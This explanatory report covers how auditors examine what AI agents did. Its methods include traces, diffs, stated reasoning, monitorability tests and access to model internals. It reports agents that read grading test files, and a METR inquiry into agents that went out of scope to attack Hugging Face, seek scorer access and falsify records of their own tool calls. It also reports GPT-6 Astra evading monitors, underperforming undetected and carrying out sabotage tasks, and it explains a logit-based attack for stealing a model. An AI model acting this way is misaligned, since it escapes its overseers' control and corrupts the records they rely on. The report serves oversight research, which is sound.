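A before-and-after comparison doesn't show what an agent read, even if reading it broke a rule. Bühler and colleagues recorded the system calls of programming agents, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. They examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In six of them, the agent had opened the test files that graded its work. Similarly, the shop's agent could look up another customer's address without changing anything.

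Other effects fall outside the snapshot. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A snapshot of the agent's machine would not include the copy on that site. If the agent sends an email, the auditor may find a copy in the outbox, provided the snapshot includes the outbox. However, an agent with access to the outbox could delete that copy, and restoring the first snapshot would not bring the message back from its recipient.

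An agent can also make a change and then undo it. It could replace a customer's bank details, send the refund and put the old details back, and the customer's record would look the same in both snapshots. The ToolSandbox benchmark covers such cases. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it checks for forbidden events and intermediate milestones as well as the final state. If the shop's database keeps a change log, the shop could use it to see every write between the two snapshots.

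Finally, as in the airline tasks, an agent can break the rules on its way to a correct final state. *τ-bench* can check particular actions, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that most tasks leave these checks out of the main score. Advani reports that *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that *τ-bench* counted as successes. These numbers are also uncertain, because the method relies partly on language models as judges.

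### Reading the diff together with the trace

A trace can supply many of the reads, messages and intermediate steps that a diff lacks, but a diff can show what a script changed. In another experiment by Bühler and colleagues, a malicious script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program that stores and shares versions of code, so a later upload could have sent the code to the attacker. The trace had a single entry for running the script. The researchers' rules on system calls missed the change all four times, because the script only edited a file in a folder where the agent was allowed to write. A diff that included Git's settings would have shown the new address.

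The two records are most useful together when the agent's report is false. Suppose the agent tells the customer that $340 is on its way, but the diff shows no refund. The message was wrong, and the trace can help to explain why:

| Trace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No call to the refund tool | The agent reported a payment it never attempted |
| A refund call that returned an error | The agent ignored or misread the error |
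| A refund call that returned a confirmation | The tool confirmed a payment that didn't go through, or the payment record is outside the snapshot |

In the third case, the model may have reported exactly what the tool returned, so an auditor who relied on the diff alone could wrongly blame the model.

The opposite mismatch is a refund in the diff with no refund call in the trace. Another employee may have made the payment, though it should then have been removed from the diff in step 6. The agent may also have run a script that made the payment, or the trace may be incomplete. If the database shows that the agent's account wrote the entry, the auditor can rule out the employee. She then has to look for a script among the agent's other calls and, if she finds none, treat the trace as incomplete.

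## Using the agent's stated reasoning as evidence

The trace and the diff can establish that the shop's agent paid $340 without a manager's approval, but they can't show why. What the model wrote before the refund call might. Suppose the auditor finds one of these invented passages just before event 4 of the trace:

| What the model wrote | What the auditor learns | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
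| "Refunds up to $500 don't need approval." | Which rule the model thought applied | An outdated rule in memory or in the context |
| "The approval tool is down, so I'll go ahead." | Why it skipped a step | A failed call to `request_approval` in the trace |
| "If this fails, I'll split it into two refunds of $170." | What it planned to do next | Split refunds in the agent's other runs |

The third passage would appear nowhere else in the records of this run, because the first refund went through and the agent never needed its backup plan. The second passage may well be false. The trace contains no call to the approval tool, so unless something in the context reported an outage, the model made the claim up.

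### Which text the auditor has

AI companies can read the full reasoning of their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open model. Customers of a closed model more often get a summary, which may omit a sentence that matters to the audit. Some providers hide the reasoning entirely, partly for commercial reasons.

When an auditor asks for an explanation after the run, the model has to work out its reasons from whatever is left in the context, much as an outside reader would, because it keeps nothing between calls. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, tested something close to this by giving a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the trace of a finished run and asking it to explain what the agent had done. For two of the three agents, the same model had also done the original work. In 46% of cases, human evaluators flatly disagreed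 that the explanation was faithful to the trace. Of 23 explanations that a language model also judged, it rated 83% positively overall, while the humans rated 22% positively. An auditor who has another model check an agent's explanation could therefore end up accepting one that is fluent but unfaithful to the trace.

### Measuring what a monitor can learn from reasoning

A model's monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect facts about its behaviour from what it writes. OpenAI researchers proposed a set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the three types:

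- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's input or environment, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence that the change influenced the model's behaviour.
- **Process tests** use questions that the model answered correctly. The monitor has to find a valid route to the answer in the reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** use a property of the behaviour that researchers have labelled independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. The monitor has to detect that property.

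In an intervention test for the shop, a tester could run the same refund request with and without an angry sentence from the customer. Before giving the agent's reasoning to a monitor, the tester would have to confirm that the sentence changed what the agent did, since reasoning can't reveal an influence that didn't exist. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses OpenAI's metric, drops cases where the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour in fewer than 5% of instances.

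That metric, called g-mean², multiplies the detection rate by the share of good cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

On this metric, the three thresholds for the fourteen refunds in the first section would score 0.25, 0.675 and 0.70. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The strictest threshold scores no better than a coin flip, yet some shops would have to choose it. The metric is therefore better suited to comparing models than to choosing a threshold.

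Another score corrects for successes that would have happened without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes it from a benchmark called MonitorBench. Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80%. At least half of the successes with the hint are due to it, so even a perfect monitor might flag only half of them. A monitor that flags 40% of the successes with the hint therefore scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The score is capped at 1 and has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flags every success gets the maximum score.

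OpenAI's tests also compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. For an auditor with a good trace, the difference in performance between the last two matters most, because it measures what the reasoning adds. That difference probably depends heavily on the rule being checked. A few lines of code can detect an unapproved $340 refund from the actions alone. But two $170 refunds on the same order look the same whether the customer returned two items or the agent was avoiding the limit, and the agent's reasoning could show which it was.

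### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contains. The system card, a longer safety document published with the model, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decrease.

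*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that the system card distinguishes ordinary tests from adversarial ones. Monitorability fell even in ordinary tests, where OpenAI did nothing to change the signals the model gave its monitors. In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors. Astra could then deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

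Controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, was much higher for Astra (60.9%) than for Sol (16.1%), according to system card figures reported by the news site Forkast. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had presented the lack of this ability as good news in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models, and the relationship varied with the kind of control and the monitoring test. A model that can change its reasoning on request may still produce informative reasoning when nobody asks it to change it.

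Astra's design may make stated reasoning less useful as evidence in later models. It uses looped layers, which process the same activations several times before the model writes a token, so the model can do more of its work without writing any text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. This worried them more than Astra's own reasoning did.

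Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less reliable as evidence. If the automated graders that score a model's work have access to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that raises its score. OpenAI tries to keep reasoning out of grading for this reason, but it has disclosed that graders accidentally had access to it in some training runs of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. An outside auditor can't check what the graders had access to.

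### How much weight the text can bear

The case for relying on an agent's stated reasoning is that no other common record contains its beliefs and plans in plain words. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, calls reading it a core part of the company's work against misaligned behaviour, although he is "deeply worried" by the downward trend. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning when using it internally. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides its real reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

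Sceptics reply that the stated reasoning may not reflect what determined the action. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour, the newsletter Transformer reports. When researchers told several models to answer a question while writing about something else, only Astra managed it. Even in mid-2025, a paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

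For policy audits, the sceptics' point matters more than OpenAI's reassurance might suggest. Noticing that $340 is more than $200 takes very little reasoning, so the shop's agent could recognise the limit and ignore it without mentioning it. The absence of any mention is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't knowingly exceed the limit.

But *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that reasoning can be useful even when it is a poor explanation. If the model wrote "this is over the limit, but the customer has waited long enough", the auditor knows that the model had been given the limit before it paid. The customer's wait may not have been the deciding reason, so she can leave that question open.

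### METR's audit of the Hugging Face attack

The largest public audit of this kind followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

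OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data from them. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. It let METR publish thirty passages of raw reasoning, so readers of the report see many others only in paraphrase. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the report's LessWrong post still objected to the terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

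The agents' stated reasoning showed that they knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A log of actions would have shown that the agents exceeded their instructions, but would have given little evidence that they knew it. The reasoning also revealed an intention that was never carried out. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea when another agent objected.

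METR was less certain about motive. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without solving them. They might have attacked Hugging Face to steal answers or to learn how the automated scorer worked, and METR concluded that the second motive seemed to dominate. Its main count comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Any sign of it | Main motive |
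|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | About 60% |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 | About 30% |

The first column barely separates the two explanations, since most agents showed signs of both. The conclusion depends on the second column, where a language model decided which motive came first. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Both columns also cover only the reasons the agents wrote down, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced agents that would act on those reasons.

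The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI never switched on such a check. This belief explains much of the agents' otherwise puzzling activity, including their attempts to falsify records of their own tool calls. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the falsified calls looked like small tests.

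Here the agent's stated reasoning helped expose false entries in the tool trace, which auditors usually trust more than the model's words. After one command returned an invented result, the agent wrote that the falsification had worked. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. It isn't sure why, but suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. A model with other training might well behave differently.

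The transcripts were far too long for three people to analyze, so METR delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR acknowledges that these analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change in harmless-sounding terms, and the analyst's account never made clear that this was deceptive. METR can't rule out that the analysts lied. Its estimates also varied with the wording of the question. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria gave estimates of about 50%.

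Missing data was a smaller problem. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agent and exact action behind each one. They succeeded for 93, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The evidence that agents knowingly went out of scope is strong, because many of them plainly wrote that they were doing so, but the ranking of their motives is more tentative.

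### Comparing what an agent treats as settled with its evidence

An auditor can also infer what an agent believed from what it did next. Vineis and colleagues do this in their main method, which splits the user's goal into separate requirements and checks at each step whether the agent next acts as if a requirement were settled. The method looks for evidence in the trace and separates what came from the agent, such as its reflections and tool inputs, from what the environment returned. A language model proposes these entries with pointers to the relevant lines, and ordinary code discards unsupported ones and assigns a label.

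In the refund example, the requirement would be that a manager has approved the refund. When the agent calls the refund tool, it treats this requirement as met.

| Evidence of approval before the payment | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Ungrounded |
| Only the model's own statement that a manager agreed | Self Grounded |
| A result from the approval tool | Externally Grounded |

The agent in the example gets the first label, which the method counts as a mismatch. Other labels cover the opposite mistake, such as when an agent receives an approval and carries on as if it hadn't. However, the method counts "Self Grounded" as a match between behaviour and evidence, so an agent that invents a manager's consent and then pays would pass. For approvals, the auditor should therefore accept only external evidence.

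To test the method, human annotators built reference reports for 32 traces. The method reproduced 81.6% of the entries on average, while the same small model reproduced 6.1% when it filled in the whole report from a single prompt. Any error in an entry made the whole entry count as wrong. A stronger model might do much better from one prompt. All the tasks were question answering, so the results don't show how well the method handles refunds or file changes. The method scored lowest, at 64.4%, on eight traces that recorded mostly the agent's own reasoning and no explicit tool calls. Eight traces are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that reasoning is easier to interpret alongside a record of actions.

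### Asking the model to state its judgement first

The shop could also make its agent fill in a field such as "approval needed: yes or no" before every refund. The auditor would then have a statement made at the time of the decision, even if the provider hides the rest of the reasoning. Filling in the field would not necessarily make the agent more careful.

*Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on a related problem. Models read four records about a user and had to decide whether to use the remembered information, ignore it, update it or ask the user. The 160 cases were divided into 40 groups of four, and only the records changed within a group, while the request stayed the same. In one version of the prompt, the model also had to state the condition of the memory, for example that a newer record had replaced it.

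| Version of the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 44.0% correct | 54.8% correct |
| Model also states the condition | 44.6% | 58.1% |
| Prompt defines the four conditions, model states only its decision | 53.1% | 59.8% |

The gains from the definitions were both statistically significant, but neither gain from stating the condition was. The definitions may have helped partly by revealing something about the answers, since each condition corresponded to exactly one right decision. An earlier set of 480 cases suggested large gains from a prompt that included a stated condition. Chen and colleagues stopped treating that result as proof because the prompt changed several things at once and a simple word-frequency classifier could get about 90% of the cases right.

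In another test, the prompt stated the correct condition but didn't explain which decision it called for. The two models decided correctly in 52.7% and 65.0% of cases. Stating a wrong condition instead lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so the stated condition did affect their decisions, but a correct one was far from enough to make them decide reliably. Both models are much less capable than current ones, and the experiment tested only a choice among four options, without any tool calls.

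A field where the agent records its judgement still takes little work to add, and it helps auditors classify some failures. If the agent writes "approval needed: no" for a $340 refund, the auditor should check which approval rule, if any, was in the agent's context. If it writes "yes" and issues the refund without approval, the error came after that judgement, and a runtime that compared the field with the refund call could have blocked the payment.

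## Why closed model APIs rarely give access to internals, and what auditors use instead

A shop can collect its agent's tool calls, the changes in its own databases and any reasoning the provider shares. A closed model API returns the model's output but not its weights or activations. The shop can't collect the activations itself, because they exist only on the provider's computers, where the model runs.

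### What the APIs return

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave customers a model's messages and tool calls in full, but not its reasoning. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, though customers can get a summary written by a second model. OpenAI also doesn't show its models' reasoning tokens, but offers summaries through its API.

| Output | Anthropic | OpenAI |
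|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Readable reasoning | Summary, off by default on newer models | Summary, optional |
| Full reasoning | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy, or a reference to a stored response |
| Activations | No | No |

The shop has to choose these settings before the run. If it leaves Anthropic's default in place on a newer model, the summary field in the log will be empty. An empty summary can also result from a fault. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a respondent confirmed that GPT-5.4 and two other models returned nothing when a customer asked for a concise summary. An empty summary therefore doesn't show that the model didn't reason. With OpenAI's models, an auditor can check whether it did from the exact number of reasoning tokens in the response.

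Anthropic warns that on several Claude models, asking the agent to write out its reasoning in an ordinary reply can lead to a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". A field like "approval needed: yes or no" probably won't trigger this refusal, because it contains only a conclusion. Anthropic also has a test feature that returns the short progress updates some models write between tool calls. An update written just before a refund could be useful to the shop.

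The encrypted copies are worth keeping even though the shop can't read them. Anthropic's servers decrypt them when a customer sends them back in the next request, so Anthropic could in principle recover the reasoning in a serious dispute.

Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, at least for some models. A model computes these from its last layer of activations, so they are the closest an ordinary customer can get to an internal measurement. If the shop's model had given `issue_refund` a probability of 50% and `request_approval` 45%, the auditor would know that the choice was close. But a model that reasons first has often made its choice before it writes the tool's name, so the probability may be near 100% even if the choice was close.

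### Why providers keep activations to themselves

The most obvious reason closed model APIs rarely give access to internals is that it could help someone steal the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities to recover the last layer of commercial models through their ordinary APIs.

The attack relies on how a model produces its output. The last layer gives a list **h** of d activations. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix **W** to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

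**z** = **W** · **h**

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the model's width, d, is only a few thousand. However many lists of logits an attacker collects, they can vary in at most d independent directions. Once she has more than d lists, she can count those directions to learn d. The same calculation gives her **W**, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI's API didn't return full lists of logits. It returned logarithms of probabilities for the top few tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. That was enough. Suppose the attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top few, and leaves the normally likeliest token r alone. The API returns

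- y_i = z_i + B − c
- y_r = z_r − c

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. She doesn't know c, but it disappears when she subtracts one line from the other: z_i − z_r = y_i − y_r − B. Repeating this for every token gives her the whole list of logits, up to a constant. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

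Activations would make copying a model much easier. An attacker who received **h** could find d by counting the numbers in it, and could solve for **W** directly. With the activations on both sides of a layer, she could train a copy of that layer on its own instead of imitating the whole network from its text. This is a good reason not to send full activations to every customer, but a much weaker reason to refuse a single score from a probe, which would reveal very little about the model. However, a customer who saw the score live could try to evade the probe by rewording a request until the score fell.

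Privacy is another possible reason. Activations encode the text the model is reading, so someone who obtained them might be able to reconstruct parts of a conversation. This matters if the activations go to a third party, or if the provider keeps them after a customer has asked it to delete the text. It matters less when the shop asks for activations from its own refund conversations, since it already has the text. Even then, the activations might reveal instructions that the provider added and the shop never saw.

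The amount of data is another reason closed APIs rarely give access to internals. The figures below are for a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with each number stored in two bytes.

| What the provider saves | Size |
|---|---|
| One layer at one token | 16 KB |
| All 80 layers at one token | 1.3 MB |
| One layer for 10,000 tokens | 164 MB |
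| All 80 layers for 10,000 tokens | 13 GB |

If the shop handled 10,000 refund conversations a day, each 10,000 tokens long, saving the activations from every layer at every token would take 131 terabytes a day. Saving one layer at the last token before each refund call would take 164 megabytes a day. Researchers often need no more than that. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) took activations mainly from a single layer at the last token before the model's decision. Storage therefore rules out only the broadest requests. It is probably a smaller obstacle than the engineering work, because the provider would have to change its serving software to save the right activations for the right customer and rebuild its probes whenever it changed the model.

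Trade secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. The number of layers and the length of each list reveal part of the model's design, and Anthropic protects this information even from evaluators who work in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because these evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when there is a strong enough need, after an internal review. A provider could avoid revealing its design by computing the readout itself and returning only the result.

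Together, these reasons justify withholding raw activations from the public, but not withholding every narrow measurement from an auditor bound by a contract.

### Whether an audit needs more than outputs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for deeper access. They distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. They also define outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

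Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try every input, so a model may behave well in all of an auditor's tests and badly in a rare situation she didn't think of. Gradients let her search for such situations systematically, and if she has the weights, she can retrain the model a little to find out whether it has abilities it normally doesn't display. Outputs also reveal little about what caused them, so an auditor who has only outputs may settle on a plausible but wrong explanation. To guard against leaks, Casper and colleagues propose legal agreements, secure rooms on the company's premises, and tools that let auditors run analyses remotely without receiving the weights.

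*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. This lets them test situations that haven't happened yet, use the same tests on any model, and repeat queries using few resources. The results are also certain to match how the system behaves in practice, whereas a finding about its internals still has to be connected to behaviour. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when stronger access is necessary, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem.

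Access to a model's activations does not guarantee that auditors will learn more than they could from the visible text. In one of Sinha's main tests, a simple classifier using the visible text predicted unsafe tool calls as well as a probe of the activations did.

At least for agents, outside-the-box access can matter more than either side's main claim suggests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent for security flaws. Early access helped its team understand the system's architecture. The team found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a hijacking attack on the model. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The flaws were partly in ordinary software, and auditors could not have found that part by reading the model's internals.

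How much access the shop needs depends on what its auditor wants to know. The trace and the diff already show the unapproved payment, so activations would mainly help the auditor judge whether the model had encoded the rule, or help stop a payment in time. Casper and colleagues' argument is most convincing when an auditor must certify that a model has no dangerous behaviour anywhere, which requires far more than checking one refund.

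### Evaluators inside the companies

Several arrangements give auditors more access than a public API but less than a copy of the weights. In the most limited of these, the provider lets outsiders see more of the text a model produces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. OpenAI had already given some outside testers direct access to reasoning, as it reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

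A provider could also run a probe for its customers. The shop would send the identifier of a request and receive a score. It would have to trust the provider about what the score measured, but the auditor could test the score's performance without access to activations. She could pick several hundred old refund conversations whose outcomes she knew, submit them in random order without the outcomes, and calculate the AUROC herself.

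The most ambitious arrangement is to bring evaluators into the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The two companies' subsequent actions differed considerably.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Whether METR can read activations presumably depends on what tools those teams use. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories.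 According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

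OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, with a further study still under discussion |
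| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work comes closest to an outside party reading a model's internals. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, analyse the models with its own software, and plans to publish what it learns. But the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI find and fix problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

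OpenAI promised "deep access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of what evaluators may receive, depending on their task: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from during its training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. With a checkpoint and the right software, a researcher could read activations. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that Transluce can only use models and speak to researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

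Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the agreements, arguing that their structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. However, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

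Most of this work had not produced results by late November. METR's *Updates* listed two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November, and a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, published on 22 October. METR ran that test with a Redwood Research employee and found several new vulnerabilities. It had not yet published anything from the agreement OpenAI signed in November, and none of the summaries on its list mentions measuring activations. The strongest evidence that embedded access works therefore still concerns transcripts, documents and monitoring systems.

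These projects also examine the companies' models and practices, not what a particular customer's agent did. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, so it couldn't investigate the shop's refund even if the shop asked.

### What the law requires

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could probably use this power to obtain activations, but the model provider's customers could not.

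The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can choose to sign, asks them to give outside evaluators of the most powerful models the most capable version, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the chains of thought of both. It doesn't list activations, and it exempts models that are no riskier than ones already assessed. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give anyone access. The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a promise of independent assessments, but it is voluntary.

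A shop that wants activations from a closed model therefore has to negotiate for them, and a small customer has little to bargain with.

### Using an open-weight agent instead

The simplest way to get all four kinds of evidence is to run the agent on a model whose weights are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduces two such models. OpenAI designed them for agents that use tools, and their licence allows commercial use. They also provide their full chain of thought, which OpenAI's hosted models don't, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A shop that ran one on its own computers could save any activation, keep the exact version for as long as it needed, and repeat a run years later.

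The shop would have to accept a less capable model in return. The two gpt-oss models date from August 2025, and closed models have improved a great deal since then. That may not matter much for looking up orders and applying a $200 limit, but in complicated disputes a weaker model could make enough extra mistakes to outweigh the benefit of a better audit. The shop would also take over security and maintenance from the provider.

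Switching to a model with accessible internals only helps auditors examine future refunds. If the old agent ran on a closed model and paid out a $340 refund, a readout from its replacement can't show why, because the replacement has different weights and training. It may follow a rule that the old agent ignored, or ignore one that the old agent followed.

### Replaying the trace through an open model

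An auditor who wants to investigate the old agent can give its saved context to an open model and read that model's activations. For the refund, she would:

1. take the exact text that the closed model received before event 4, the refund call;
2. convert it to the format that the open model expects, including the tool definitions;
3. run the open model on it and save the activations at the last token;
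4. apply a probe that she has trained on other conversations, which she has replayed in the same way.

The text used to compute the activations has to stop before the refund call. Sinha found that some early results were too good because the text still contained the proposed tool call, which exposed the answer to the probe. Sinha also records whether activations were computed from the exact original text or from a reconstruction. If an auditor rebuilds the text from a chat history, a difference in wording or order could create a signal that was absent from the original run.

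Even a perfect copy of the text would leave a basic problem. Let **x** be the text in the shop's log, **r** the closed model's hidden reasoning, and A what it did next. The activations of the closed model depend on both **x** and **r**. The activations of the open model, g(**x**), depend only on **x**. Anyone who already has **x** therefore learns nothing further about A from the replay:

P(A | **x**, g(**x**)) = P(A | **x**)

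Suppose the shop's agent handled two refunds with identical contexts, but asked a manager about one and paid the other straight away. Replaying both contexts through the open model would produce the same activations, and so the same score. The closed model behaved differently perhaps because of its hidden reasoning or randomness in how it chooses tokens, but the open model's activations wouldn't reflect the cause. The replay also wouldn't show the change if a provider retrained its model to follow approval rules more strictly.

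The closed model's own activations could be more informative here because they would carry some information about **r**, which the shop's auditor lacks. Hidden reasoning therefore makes access to internals more valuable while making a replay less faithful.

Looped layers like those in GPT-6 Astra could widen this gap, because an auditor couldn't fully reproduce the model's reasoning even from an unencrypted chain of thought. According to Fortune, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looped layers to keep the reasoning legible.

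A replay is still useful for analysing text. An open model's activations may summarise a long conversation better than a list of keywords would, and a probe trained on them could pick out the refunds that a person should look at first. A replay can also suggest experiments. If the probe detects the approval rule near the start of the context but not in the middle, the auditor has a reason to test whether the closed model misses it there too. But she can't report the result of the replay as something the closed model knew or intended.

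### Rerunning the closed model

To learn about the closed model itself, the auditor has to use its API. She can resend the saved context, perhaps 20 times, and count how often the model pays without approval. She can then change one thing, such as the position of the approval rule, and count again. Unlike a replay on another model, this tests the system that made the payment, but it doesn't reveal why the model paid in the original run.

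Encrypted reasoning complicates these experiments. For some accounts and models, Anthropic's API returns an error if a customer changes the instructions, tools or messages that came before an encrypted block of reasoning. The auditor can remove the blocks, but then the model no longer has its earlier reasoning. If she adds the refund rule and removes the blocks in the same test, she can't tell which change affected the result, so she also needs a comparison run in which she only removes the blocks.

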